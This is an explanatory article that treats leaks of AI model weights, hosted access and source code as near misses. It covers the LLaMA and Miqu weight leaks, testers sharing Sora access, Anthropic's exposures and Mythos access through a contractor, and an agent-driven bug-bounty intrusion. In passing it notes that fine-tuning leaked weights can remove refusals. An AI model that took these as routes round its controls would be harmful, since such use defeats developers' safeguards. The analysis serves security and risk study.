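# Accidental and unauthorized releases of AI models and code as near misses

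## What AI developers hand out, and how it reaches people it was not meant for

Some companies that train AI models let anyone download them. Others keep their models on their own computers and sell access, and many give a few chosen customers early access to new models. Several times since 2023, a model, access to a model or the code around it has reached people the developer did not intend to have it. This happened to Meta, the French company Mistral and OpenAI, and more than once in the spring of 2026 to Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models.

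These events, which news reports tend to call leaks, differed greatly in what was lost. Some gave outsiders a permanent copy of a model, while another gave them about three hours' use of a model that stayed on the company's servers. An event was a near miss if a safeguard failed and serious harm was possible but did not follow. Judging that requires knowing what got out and how.

### What can escape

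A model is a long list of numbers, called *weights*, that training adjusts until the model gives useful answers. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review of the science of AI risk, anyone with a model's weights can study, change and share the model, and run it on their own or rented computers. They can also fine-tune it, which means training it a little further on their own examples. A hospital might do this to get better medical notes. But a model's refusals of dangerous requests also come from training, so someone who wants to remove them can fine-tune the model on harmful examples.

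A developer cannot take weights back once the public can download them. GitHub and Hugging Face, two sites where people share code and models, can delete the copies they host, which stops many casual wrongdoers but does not remove copies on private disks. The developer also cannot see how people use those copies. If it finds a flaw, it can publish a corrected version but cannot make anyone install it.

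A file of weights is useful only to someone with the hardware to run it. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) estimates that Llama 3.1 405B, a large model that Meta publishes openly, needs at least eight Nvidia H100 chips at roughly $25,000 each, or about $200,000 before the cost of servers. That assumes the user stores each weight in eight bits instead of sixteen, a form of compression called quantization. At the original precision, the model needs at least eleven chips. But cost keeps hardly anyone from running a model with seven or eight billion weights. A version of the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 with eight billion can run on a personal computer, and the smallest of the four LLaMA models that leaked in 2023 had seven billion, according to CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online*.

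Weights can't be used without *inference code*, the program that loads them, feeds in the user's words and turns the output back into text. It differs from training code, which the developer uses to make the weights. A company can release one and keep the other, as Meta does when it publishes inference code for its Llama models but no training code. Inference code without weights gives a recipient no model. Training code is more useful to a competitor, and Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, places it among the components that make a model easier to replicate. A rival who obtained it would still have to assemble the data and pay for the computing, and a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars to develop. The code may not run outside the company, because it can depend on internal libraries. As with weights, anyone who has copied the code keeps it, but what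 they can do with it depends on what else they have. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) ties the risks of a release to the combination of parts that become public.

Most people use a model through a product that has its own software, which engineers call the *harness*. In a programming assistant, for example, the harness reads the user's files, passes text to the model and carries out the commands that come back. Nolan (2026) explained in *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool's source code* that the harness in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, gives the model instructions for using other software and sets guardrails on its behavior. Someone with the harness's source code can learn how the product works, borrow its methods for a rival product or search it for weaknesses. They do not get the model, which stays on the developer's servers. The developer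 can withdraw the file, and the leaked version slowly goes out of date as the product changes, but the developer cannot erase the copies people have saved.

With *hosted access*, the weights stay on servers that the developer or a partner controls, and the user sends requests over the internet and receives answers. Most people do this through a website or an app. Programmers use an application programming interface (API), which lets their own software send the requests, and they identify themselves with a token, a string of characters that works much like a password. Anyone who gets the token can use the model as though they were the account holder.

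A user with hosted access can send requests to the model, keep the answers and sometimes fine-tune it within limits that the developer sets. They cannot copy the weights or remove the filters on the server. The developer can log what each user does, limit how fast they send requests and close their account. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) credits Shevlane with the term *structured access* for offering a model's capabilities through an interface so that the developer keeps these controls.

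Access to a model is sometimes revoked, and not always for every user. By mid-June 2026 a US export order had shut down some versions of Anthropic's Mythos model. Constantin reported in *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order* (2026) that ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, lost its access while some early testers, including Cisco, kept theirs. But a developer can only cut off users it knows about, and those users still have everything the model produced for them, whether video clips or a list of security flaws. With enough saved answers, they could train another model to imitate the original, which researchers call distillation.

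Documents about a model can also leak. *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing ‘step change’ in capabilities* (Nolan, 2026) revealed on March 26, 2026 that Mythos existed, after Anthropic had left internal files in public view. People who read such files learn that a model exists and how its developer rates it, but they cannot use the model.

### Forms of release

For any release, the developer decides who may have access to the model and whether those people get a copy or can only use it. Solaiman arranges the forms of access on a scale from fully closed, through hosted and API access, to downloadable and fully open. Developers can separately add a gate, a rule about who gets access, anywhere between the two ends.

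A model begins in *internal use*, when only the developer's staff can use it. Some models stay there for a long time. Google announced its image generator Imagen, and DeepMind its language model Gopher, without letting outsiders use either. The developer may next offer *early access*, letting chosen customers or testers use an unreleased model under terms it sets. OpenAI said that hundreds of artists had helped shape its video generator Sora while it was still a research preview, according to Goldman (2024) in *OpenAI’s Sora video tool was leaked by a group of artists*.

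In a *gated release*, the developer gives the model only to people or organizations it has approved. Meta said it would approve researchers for LLaMA case by case. Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding security flaws, to about 40 companies (Quiroz-Gutierrez, *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos*, 2026). A developer can also release a model more widely, by offering hosted access to everyone, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT, or by publishing the weights for anyone to download. A fully open release also includes the training data and the code. Once a developer has openly published a model's weights, nobody can leak them.

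Developers sometimes widen access in planned stages. In 2019 OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months, and studied the risks with outside partners in the meantime. Stability AI tried something similar in 2022 with the image generator Stable Diffusion by offering a hosted version first, but the weights leaked 12 days later.

Gates vary in strength. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) records that Hugging Face users often pass one just by agreeing to share a username and email address with the model's author. Stricter gates also have a weakness when the model can be downloaded. Solaiman judged gating unreliable in this case because the developer cannot fully monitor whether approved users lend out their passwords or forward the weights. The gate is still a barrier, meaning a measure that makes an unwanted release harder or limits its harm, but one recipient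 who passes on the weights is enough to make the release permanent. If the gated model is hosted instead, the developer can still close the account.

The number of approved organizations also understates how many people have access. David Lindner, chief information security officer of Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that thousands of people probably had access to Mythos across its 40 or so companies, though he was guessing as an outsider. A developer that approves a company relies on employees and contractors it has not vetted.

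### Four routes out

Suppose an invented company, Larkfield, trains a model, keeps the weights on its own servers, and lets a few testers use the model through an API.

A Larkfield engineer updates a free add-on for programmers, and the packaging script includes a folder of private source code. Strangers download the update within minutes. This is an *accidental release*, because nobody at Larkfield intended to publish the code and the people who received it did not have to bypass any security.

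In an *unauthorized release*, someone who legitimately has a model or code deliberately passes it on without permission. For example, Larkfield lends its weights to a university laboratory for a study, and a doctoral student there who believes science should be open posts them on a file-sharing site.

In *unauthorized access*, a person uses an existing means of access without permission. For example, a teenager finds a tester's token in a public code repository and uses it to make pictures with Larkfield's model. The weights stay with Larkfield, and if somebody notices the misuse, the company can cancel the token.

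In *theft by intrusion*, someone breaks through a defense and takes a copy. For example, criminals might exploit an unpatched flaw in Larkfield's storage system and download the weights. Larkfield would be no more able to recover them than if the student had posted them, and it might not know they had been taken.

These routes differ in whether the release was permitted and whether it was intended, and outsiders often struggle to establish either. Miqu, a leaked Mistral model, is a simple case because the company's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, explained it. In a post of January 31, 2024, which TechBriefly (2024) reproduced, he blamed "an over-enthusiastic employee of one of our early access customers". There is less evidence about the LLaMA leak. A Meta spokesperson told CyberScoop that some people had "tried to circumvent the approval process", without identifying them. The way Meta distributed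 the files suggests that an approved researcher may have shared them, but someone may instead have obtained approval under false pretenses.

The Mythos Preview case falls between two classes. According to Quiroz-Gutierrez's summary of Bloomberg's reporting, the group that got in included an Anthropic contractor. The group used the contractor's access and guessed where the model was from leaked knowledge of the company's past practices. The contractor had some legitimate access, but the others apparently had none. Unauthorized access is the better label because the group used the model privately and did not open it to the public.

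None of the five main episodes was a theft by intrusion. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. That finding holds only if leaks are not counted as theft, because the weights of LLaMA and Miqu had been circulating publicly for years by then.

In October 2026, the security startup Cathedral got into Anthropic's internal systems without stealing model weights. Its AI agents found paths into Anthropic's sales, personnel and IT systems in under 12 hours, as Chowdhary reported in *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* (2026). Cathedral was working under Anthropic's bug bounty, a standing offer to outsiders who find and report flaws, but Anthropic accused it of not fully following the rules. A Chinese-language account of the Washington Post's reporting, 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统*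 (2026), adds Anthropic's statement that the researchers reached neither model weights nor the code of its AI systems.

A developer's ability to recall a leak depends much more on what leaked than on how it got out. People who had LLaMA's weights or access to Sora shared them without permission. Meta could not retrieve the weights, but OpenAI blocked the shared access to Sora after about three hours, according to SiliconANGLE's *Artists briefly leak access to OpenAI’s Sora video generator* (2024).

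| Episode | Date | What escaped | Route | Could the developer recall it? | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA (Meta) | March 2023 | Weights | Unauthorized release (inferred; Meta identified nobody) | No | CyberScoop |
| Miqu (Mistral) | January 2024 | Weights, in quantized form | Unauthorized release by a customer's employee | No | TechBriefly |
| Sora (OpenAI) | November 26, 2024 | Hosted access | Unauthorized release by testers | Yes, after about three hours | Goldman; SiliconANGLE |
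| Anthropic exposures | March 26 and 31, 2026 | Draft documents, then the source code of the Claude Code harness | Accidental release | No, once outsiders had copies | Nolan |
| Claude Mythos Preview (Anthropic) | April 2026 | Hosted access | Unauthorized access, reportedly through a contractor | Yes in principle; reportedly still open on April 23 | Quiroz-Gutierrez |

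## What makes an unwanted release a near miss

Airlines and nuclear power stations have few serious accidents to learn from, so the people responsible for safety also study events that nearly became accidents. Much of their vocabulary comes from the British psychologist James Reason, who compared an organization's defenses to slices of Swiss cheese standing one behind another. Each slice is a barrier with holes in it, and an accident happens when the holes line up and a hazard passes through all of them.

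Some holes open briefly when someone makes a slip, such as attaching the wrong file. Others are latent conditions, weaknesses that existed long before the slip. Larkfield, the invented company that published private source code in an add-on, had both. An engineer forgot to check the package, and the packaging script included every folder that wasn't explicitly excluded. If Larkfield only reprimands the engineer, the same script will publish something else the next time someone forgets to check.

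The United States began collecting aviation near misses nationally after one airline's warning did not reach another. In December 1974, a TWA airliner descended too early while approaching Dulles airport, near Washington, and hit a ridge, killing all 92 people aboard. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly escaped. United warned its own pilots but had no channel for warning other airlines' pilots. In 1976, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and NASA started the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which takes confidential reports from pilots, controllers and others. NASA removes the names, and the FAA usually waives penalties for unintentional violations reported within ten days.

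Definitions of a near miss differ on whether luck must be involved. Dillon, in *Close encounters*, reserves the term for events in which someone faces a real prospect of disaster and escapes by chance, as when a random pattern of trees saves a house from a mudslide. The International Civil Aviation Organization's definition, quoted by Georgetown University, doesn't mention luck and covers any occurrence, other than an accident, that "affected or could have affected the safety of operation". If an automatic scan at Larkfield had blocked the upload, the event would fit the aviation definition but not Dillon's, because Larkfield would have installed the scan for that purpose. The wider definition is better for collecting events, but an organization has more to worry about when only luck prevented the harm.

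If criminals use Larkfield's code to break into customers' computers, the company has had an accident. If the engineer notices the folder and takes it out, the release is a success. If the package instead contains a stray copy of the canteen menu, the release is a harmless deviation, because it breaks the rules but could not have hurt anyone.

The line between harmless deviations and near misses is harder to draw. According to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Lessons Learned from “Lessons Learned”*, the nuclear industry counts a fault as a near miss if it raises the risk of damage to the reactor core enough that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission sends an inspection team. For a leaked model, someone has to estimate what the recipients could have done with it.

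### Why near misses look like successes

People are bad at recognizing near misses. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) asked students, NASA employees and NASA contractors to rate a project manager whose decisions led to a successful mission, a near miss or a failure, depending on the version. Participants rated the manager about as highly after a near miss as after a success, and both ratings differed significantly from those after a failure.

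Dillon and Tinsley then tested whether knowing about near misses changes what people do. In one experiment, all the participants saw the same failure data, but only some saw a final paragraph about near misses. There was also a computer task in which students managed a vehicle's daily operations for payoffs and could look up estimates of wheel damage. Across these studies, people with near-miss information were more likely to choose the riskier option. The researchers concluded that these people worried less about failure but did not necessarily think it was less likely.

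These were laboratory tasks with small stakes, but something similar happened at NASA. Before the space shuttle Columbia broke up in February 2003, foam from the external fuel tank had struck shuttles on at least 30 missions, according to The Human Diver's *Near-misses* (2023), an article on lessons for diving. Some people think the harmless strikes made NASA complacent. Near misses can also go unreported. BYU News' *What your company can learn from NASA's tragedies* (2014) describes Peter Madsen's study of two decades of unmanned NASA flights, which found that staff were less likely to report near misses when the agency's safety climate was poor. An AI developer may therefore report no near misses either because it had none or because it stopped looking for them.

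How people describe a near miss also affects how they respond to it. *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin, 2012) found that people who see a near miss as a disaster that did not occur underestimate later danger and take more risks. The researchers call this a *resilient* near miss, because the system seems to have coped. In a *vulnerable* near miss, people see a disaster that almost happened. Schneier (2015) drew security readers' attention to this paper in *The Effects of Near Misses on Risk Decision-Making*.

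Larkfield could announce that it withdrew the leaked file within an hour, or that 300 strangers had downloaded it by then and any of them might have been a criminal. Both statements could be true. The first describes a resilient near miss and the second a vulnerable one. The second may encourage less caution than a safety officer would hope. According to Sandman (2014), a writer on risk communication, people who hear about a vulnerable near miss are about as likely to take precautions as people who hear about no near miss at all, while hearing about a resilient one makes people substantially less careful.

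Sandman also argues that feeling reassured by near misses can be rational. A safety officer who knows how often a dangerous habit ends in an accident will treat every extra near miss as a sign of danger. Someone who doesn't know can reasonably learn from experience, and if a tank has seemed about to explode hundreds of times but never has, perhaps it was never that close. Hindsight makes the danger harder to judge, because investigators look for warning signs after a tank explodes but rarely count the same signs at tanks that didn't. Sandman's argument applies better to AI leaks, where nobody knows how many harmless leaks to expect for each harmful one, than to Dillon and Tinsley's experiment, where both groups had the failure data.

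### The argument that a harmless leak is a warning

The argument for treating such a leak as a warning has three premises:

1. A barrier failed.
2. The same kind of barrier guards more dangerous models, or will guard them.
3. Harm stayed small because the model was weak or the developer was lucky, and not because another barrier held.

If all of these are true, the next failure could do serious damage, and the developer should repair the barrier before then.

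A barrier can fail only if somebody was relying on it. Suppose Larkfield sends a download link to 5,000 researchers and asks them not to share it, but privately expects the files to be public within a week. When the files leak, Larkfield has lost nothing it was trying to keep. A developer that never relied on the restriction can fairly say that no barrier failed, but any developer has an obvious motive to say so after a leak. Its actions beforehand are better evidence, such as whether it vetted the recipients, gave safety as a reason for restricting access, or marked each copy so that it could trace a leak. Other people may also have relied on the restriction. If a government let Larkfield go ahead because only approved laboratories would have the weights, the restriction was a barrier even if Larkfield didn't expect it to hold.

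Developers can also reply that they protect dangerous models differently. A company might lend a weak model to anyone who signs a form but keep a strong one on its servers, behind several checks. A leak of the weak model would reveal little about how well the company protects the strong one. Whether this reply works depends on which measures changed. Hosting a model stops approved users from forwarding the weights, but the same employees, contractors and packaging tools may handle both models. Miqu leaked through a customer's employee in 2024, and outsiders reportedly reached Mythos Preview through a contractor in 2026, even though Anthropic had restricted access to it. These cases involved different developers, so neither proves that a company repeated its own mistake. They suggest that a developer can still depend on people outside its staff after tightening control of a model.

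Some safeguards also stop working once the weights get out. A filter on Larkfield's servers has no effect on a copy that runs somewhere else. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* makes this point about models that anyone can download. It reports that in one evaluation, GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, refused none of the cyberattack tasks and none of the biology tasks with both peaceful and harmful uses. A developer that promises better filters for its next model reduces the risk of misuse through hosted access, but does little to reduce the risk from leaked weights.

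Some people will say that a leak did more good than harm, as some did in the 2023 dispute over LLaMA. They may be right, but the barrier still failed, just as a hospital that leaves a drug cabinet unlocked has a security failure even if a nurse saves a patient by reaching the antidote quickly. The objection can change the remedy, however. If open release would do more good than harm for every model behind the barrier, the developer should remove the barrier. But a good outcome with a weak model is poor evidence that releasing a stronger one would also do more good than harm.

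Some people will say that a leak of a company's source code is an accident, not a near miss, because it does harm by letting competitors read the company's trade secrets. Sandman describes a similar disagreement about the reactor damage at Three Mile Island in 1979. The public saw a serious accident, while the nuclear industry considered it a false alarm because very little radiation escaped and nobody died. Sandman suspects that most safety professionals would call it a near miss. A source-code leak can be an accident for the developer's business and a near miss for the public, so either term is clear only when the writer names the harm.

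The argument is also harder to make for weak models, because a near miss requires that serious harm was possible. If the leaked model was too weak to cause any, the leak looks like a harmless deviation. One answer is that developers often do not know a model's limits when they release it, so harm was possible as far as anyone could tell. Another is to judge the release process as well as the model. When a small, empty plane strays onto a runway, few people are in danger, but the procedure that failed also keeps airliners apart. Likewise, the leak of a weak model can be a near miss for the release process if stronger models will go through the same process.

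### The same leak with a stronger model

Suppose Larkfield lends a model's weights to 40 university laboratories, which all promise not to share them. The model can write passable emails but little else. Within a year a student posts the weights online, and nothing bad happens. Two years later Larkfield has a model that can find unknown flaws in software and write programs to exploit them, and the company plans to lend it to the same laboratories on the same terms.

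The leak gave Larkfield good evidence that strangers can have an email-writing model without doing much damage. That evidence doesn't help with the new model, but what Larkfield learned about the laboratories does. Suppose that before the leak it considered two estimates equally likely: that each laboratory has a 0.1% chance of leaking the weights in a given year, or that each has a 1% chance. If the 40 laboratories act independently, the chance of at least one leak a year is 1 − 0.999⁴⁰, or about 4%, on the low estimate, and 1 − 0.99⁴⁰, or about 33%, on the high estimate.

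A leak in the first year is therefore about eight times as likely if the high estimate is correct. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, Larkfield should now be about 89% confident in the high estimate. Its forecast of a leak in any later year should rise from about 19% to about 30%. These numbers are invented, but any leak that is more likely at careless laboratories than at careful ones should raise the forecast. Larkfield would therefore be wrong to feel safer because nothing bad happened.

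This also limits Sandman's defense of reassurance. Larkfield may reasonably conclude that leaks of weak models seldom do harm, but it has no track record for models that can attack computers. Sandman gives a medical example of the same problem. Nurses sometimes break infection-control rules, usually without infecting anyone, and many conclude that the rules are forgiving. That confidence comes from milder infections, and it can kill them when they treat a patient with Ebola.

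If the hacking model leaks, Larkfield can't recall it, and some of the people who download it won't be students. At first, the cost of hardware will keep some of them from using it, but that limits the harm less than the email model's lack of skill does.

### What a leak adds when open models are close behind

Larkfield might answer that criminals will soon be able to download an equally good model legally. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) makes this kind of argument about restricting access to Mythos. Uren wrote it after the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, called on organizations to prepare for faster and larger attacks. Uren interprets this to mean that the agencies no longer believe anyone can limit powerful hacking abilities to well-meaning people.

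A leak adds more to what people can already do when open-weight models, which anyone can download, are further behind closed ones. Epoch AI, a research group, found that the gap has averaged four months since January 2026 on an index that combines many tests.

The gap in hacking skill may be a little longer. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured a gap of four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. The measured gap also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?* compared models on 17 benchmarks and found a gap of eight to ten months on private benchmarks but only four to six on public ones, possibly because public test questions end up in training data.

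For a model with strong hacking skills, six months is a reasonable round figure for the head start a leak gives attackers. If Larkfield's model is the best in the world and leaks on the day of its release, attackers get its abilities about six months sooner than they otherwise would. They gain about two months if it leaks four months later, and almost nothing if it leaks after open models have caught up. A leak before release could give them more than six months, because AISI compares open models with closed models that are already out.

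Six months is a long time in computer security. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that the open-weight model GLM 5.3 turned security fixes for six releases of the Firefox browser into working attacks after the fixes were published but before users received them. That supports Uren, since attackers needed no leak to get such a tool. But it also shows why a head start matters, because an attacker with a better model could exploit many such delays in half a year. A developer that gives only defenders access to a hacking model is trying to give them that time to find and fix flaws. The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* reports AISI's warning that the shrinking gap already leaves defenders less time to prepare. A leak on the first day would take away the time they still have.

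So Uren's argument implies that a leak does limited damage, but still some. It is strongest for models that are no better than what people can already download, and weakest for the few that are well ahead. However good the free alternatives are, they don't fix the barrier that failed, so Larkfield's laboratories are as likely to leak the next model as they were the last one.

### Three questions for each case

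Three questions can separate a near miss from an accident, a harmless deviation or a success.

1. **Which barrier failed?** The answer should be a specific measure that someone relied on, such as a contract with a customer or a check on the contents of a software package. "Security" is too vague, because nobody could tell whether the developer had repaired it. Where the developer has not explained the event, the answer may be an inference from how it distributed the files.

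2. **What limited the harm?** It may have been another barrier, such as the power to close an account, or it may have been the model's weakness, the cost of running it or the good intentions of the people who got it. A lack of reported harm is weak evidence here, since people who misuse leaked weights have no reason to announce it. If serious harm did follow, the event was an accident.

3. **Would that limit hold next time?** The Human Diver recommends a similar question after a dive that went well: which factors, if changed, would have made it a failure, and how easily could they change? For a leaked model, the factor most likely to change is the ability of the next one. A developer can close accounts just as quickly when the model behind them is stronger, provided it notices the intruder. It can't count on the next model being too weak to do harm.

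The laboratories' promise not to share the weights failed to contain Larkfield's email-writing model, but the harm was small because the model lacked skill. The same promise protects the hacking model, which is skilled enough that its release could do more harm.

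## The LLaMA and Miqu leaks, where copies could not be recalled

Meta and Mistral each gave a model's weights to a limited group of outsiders, and both sets ended up on public websites. Meta sent takedown notices and within five months published the next version of its model for almost anyone to download. Mistral's chief executive appears to have asked only for attribution.

### How LLaMA got out

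Meta announced LLaMA, a family of four language models, on February 24, 2023. Meta's *Introducing LLaMA* (2023) explained that smaller models would help researchers who lacked large amounts of computing equipment. People had to apply for the weights, and Meta decided case by case. The license allowed only noncommercial use and focused on research, according to ZDNET's *Meta's little LLaMA model comes with big benefits for AI researchers*.

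Before LLaMA, in November 2022, Meta let anyone use Galactica, a chatbot trained on scientific texts. Galactica cited nonexistent papers on topics such as the benefits of eating crushed glass, and Meta shut it down after three days of criticism. Goldman (2024), in *How Mark Zuckerberg has fully rebuilt Meta around Llama*, quotes Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, giving that criticism as the reason for restricting LLaMA. He wrote that the last time Meta had offered everyone a language model, people "threw vitriol at our face".

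Joelle Pineau, who led Meta's AI research, gave a reason that had more to do with safety. Many people would have liked LLaMA to be completely open, she told VentureBeat in the spring of 2023, but "I don't think that's the responsible thing to do today." She said this after the leak, so it is weaker evidence of Meta's earlier thinking than LeCun's complaint about Galactica is.

On March 3, a week after Meta began taking applications, somebody posted a torrent of LLaMA on the anonymous message board 4chan. People who download a torrent pass pieces of the file to one another, so there is no central copy for a company to delete. Tech Newsday's *Meta’s LLaMA leaks* (2023) gives the poster's username as "llamanon" and dates the post a day earlier. CyberScoop reported that somebody then proposed adding the torrent link to Meta's own GitHub page, where anyone can suggest changes for Meta to accept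 or refuse. The proposal was presumably a joke, since Meta would have been advertising the leaked copy if it had accepted.

The files were genuine. The Verge's *Meta’s powerful AI language model has leaked online* reported that Matthew Di Ferrante, a machine learning engineer, had compared them with the official version and found that they matched. Meta would not discuss the files' authenticity or origin with The Verge. Its spokesperson told CyberScoop that the company still believed its release strategy balanced "responsibility and openness". *Meta’s large language model leak awakens debate* (Guzman, 2023) reported that Meta also said it would not give up its open research practices.

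### The download link inside the torrent

Shawn Presser, an independent AI researcher with the username shawwn, gave a more detailed account in an interview with The Verge and published the transcript. His download of the torrent was going to take more than 16 hours, so he looked through the files that had already arrived. One of them contained a working link to Meta's own copy of LLaMA. Presser concluded that Meta had sent the link to an approved applicant, who had leaked the model and left the link in the torrent by accident.

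Presser told other people about the link, and Meta disabled it within two hours. It was about two in the morning, and he was at a party with friends. He went down to the basement and spent 90 minutes copying the models to a storage service that doesn't charge for downloads. Then he changed his download script to use the new copy. On his GitHub page (shawwn), he wrote that the four models totaled about 235 gigabytes and reported downloading them all in under two hours.

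Meta could therefore revoke only the link, and it did so quickly. That would have helped if Meta had acted before anyone used it, but the torrent had already spread the same files by the time Presser found the link.

Presser did not think a Meta employee was responsible. He guessed that Meta had generated a separate link for each person it approved. If so, Meta could look up who had received the link in the torrent, but a match would not prove who posted the files, because someone else might have used that person's account or been given a copy. Zuckerberg later told the podcaster Lex Fridman that LLaMA had leaked because Meta shared it with so many researchers. His remark makes an approved recipient the most likely source but does not identify which one.

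### Meta's takedown notices

On March 20, a firm acting for Meta sent GitHub a copyright notice about Presser's page. The page offered a script that downloaded the weights from elsewhere, and the notice covered sites that helped people download the weights as well as sites that hosted them. Meta (2023) asked GitHub to cut off access and take action against the account holder. It also alleged that most of the copies other users had made of Presser's project infringed. GitHub applied the notice to the whole network of 403 repositories (project folders).

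GitHub later restored Presser's page. According to Plagiarism Today's *3 Count*, which summarizes reporting by Business Insider, the affected user had filed a counter-notice arguing that copyright did not protect the material, and Meta apparently took no further legal action. The argument had some merit, because copyright protects human expression and a computer sets a model's weights during training. A developer whose weights leak may therefore have no copyright to enforce.

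Meta also asked Hugging Face to take down a page for LLaMA that a user had published. In *Legal issue(s)*, osanseviero announced that the site was investigating the request and asked both sides to comment, preferably in public.

These notices may have made LLaMA harder for casual users to find, but they could not stop the torrent, which had been spreading for 17 days when Meta wrote to GitHub. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, told Goldman that the failed attempt to keep the model private "felt a bit like Swiss cheese". James Reason's Swiss cheese model of accidents has several layers of defense, but once Meta had sent someone the weights, little besides that person's promise kept them private.

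### How dangerous LLaMA seemed

Jeffrey Ladish, a cybersecurity researcher, predicted that the leak would lead to a flood of personalized spam and phishing (tricking people into giving away passwords or money). Chris Meserole of the Brookings Institution told CyberScoop that the leak had produced the worst combination, because most of the public still had no easy access to LLaMA but any malicious person who looked for it could get it.

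Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, worried more about abilities that nobody had discovered yet. He wrote that models like LLaMA had "broadly unknown capabilities", so each widely distributed model gave people another chance to find a dangerous one. Anthropic competed with Meta and sold access to a closed model, so it had an interest in the argument. But Clark was right that it is bad to discover a dangerous ability only after publication, when the developer can no longer withdraw the model.

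Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, two researchers whom The Verge quoted, said they knew of no documented malicious use of language models so far, despite repeated warnings that it would become widespread. They did not count students cheating or websites publishing bad AI journalism, because the people responsible did not mean to cause harm.

LLaMA was also awkward to use. Meta had trained it to continue text but had not tuned it for conversation, so people could not simply ask it questions as they would ask ChatGPT. Many early users thought it was bad, but Presser blamed the default settings in Meta's code, which let the model repeat itself endlessly, and got much better answers after changing them. Stella Biderman, director of the research group EleutherAI, expected hardware to be the main obstacle, since most people did not own computers that could run the largest version.

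That obstacle was already shrinking. Within days of the leak, a commenter whom Presser quoted was running the largest version on one rented processor for $1.50 an hour. Presser thought the benefits would easily outweigh the harm. He compared LLaMA with GPT-2, which people had also called dangerous to release but hardly anyone worried about four years later. He did accept that letting anyone experiment with such models might become dangerous within the next ten years.

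Biderman pointed to a different harm. She told The Verge that if researchers break the terms on which a company shares its work, companies will trust researchers less and share less. Approved researchers who followed the terms would then lose access because of someone else's violation.

### The senators' letter

On June 6, 2023, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, the Democratic chair and senior Republican of the Senate Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, and the Law (2023), wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. They put the word "leak" in quotation marks and argued that Meta had protected LLaMA so lightly that it should have expected the model to spread.

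The senators did not oppose open release in general. They accepted that outsiders can find flaws in an open model and that open models stop a few companies from controlling the field. But they complained that Meta seemed not to have seriously assessed the risk beforehand. They found little in LLaMA's research paper about testing or preventing abuse, apart from measurements of bias. They also described asking both ChatGPT and LLaMA to write a note from someone pretending to be a person's son who needed money, which ChatGPT refused to do and LLaMA did.

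That comparison is a little unfair to Meta, which gave researchers a raw model partly so that they could study its faults. But it does show how much depended on the approval process, because LLaMA lacked the refusal training that might have hindered a fraudster who obtained it.

The letter contained nine questions and set a deadline of June 15. The senators asked how many researchers Meta had approved before the leak and by what criteria, whom it had consulted about the risk, and which technical and administrative safeguards were meant to stop the weights from spreading. They also asked what Meta had done during training to prevent abuse and how it was tracking copies after the leak, and they requested any takedown notices. They also asked what Meta had learned from the leak and whether it had changed its policies as a result.

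The senators also asked whether Meta had considered letting researchers use LLaMA through an API or in a restricted environment on its own computers. Such limits would have ruled out experiments that require direct access to the weights, so the senators asked when Meta considered full access necessary. They also asked whether it had any rule for deciding that a model was too capable to publish. The remaining questions were about public documentation and Meta's use of its customers' data.

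Zuckerberg declined to comment to VentureBeat on the letter, but told employees at a company meeting that Meta remained committed to an open approach to AI research.

### The case against the letter

Christopher Manning, director of Stanford's AI laboratory, defended the release, arguing that LLaMA was not very powerful. It was smaller and less capable than the best models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and not dramatically bigger than models that volunteers had already published. Manning acknowledged that people could use it for spam or disinformation but did not consider the risk unacceptable. He thought governments should often regulate how people use a technology rather than its availability.

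Manning also argued that the leak had made little difference, because a research institute backed by the United Arab Emirates had since published Falcon, a better model with 40 billion weights. This resembles Uren's argument about Mythos and has the same weakness. LLaMA was the most powerful language model available to the public when it leaked in March, according to CyberScoop, and Falcon was new in June, so the leak still gave people a head start of up to three months.

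Vipul Ved Prakash, who ran a company building an open replacement for LLaMA, dismissed the senators' fears about spam. He had helped create a widely used anti-spam system and said spammers had much cheaper ways to write their messages. He compared language models to programming languages, which criminals also use but nobody tries to restrict. The comparison works for general tools, but it would not help defend publishing a model that can carry out a whole attack by itself.

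Some critics objected to the letter's politics. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favors free markets, saw it as intimidation. He said that the senators were not proposing a law but were implying an "or else", and that similar pressure on companies that host open models could restrict those models without legislation. Steven Weber, a professor at Berkeley, suspected that Microsoft was afraid of open competitors and was working through its partner OpenAI. The only evidence he offered was Microsoft's hostility to the open-source system Linux in the 1990s.

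The best of these replies show that LLaMA was poorly suited to causing harm, but not that Meta had vetted its researchers well or planned for a leak, which was most of what the senators asked about. A critic could accept that the model was harmless and still think Meta had been careless with it.

### From restricted LLaMA to open Llama 2

On July 18, 2023, Meta released Llama 2 for research and commercial use. Anyone could download the weights, although companies with more than 700 million monthly users faced restrictions. Meta did not disclose the training data. According to *Mark Zuckerberg just made Meta's A.I. models open source* (Confino, 2023), outside testers had tried to make the model misbehave before its release. Meta also published rules against using it for crime or warfare.

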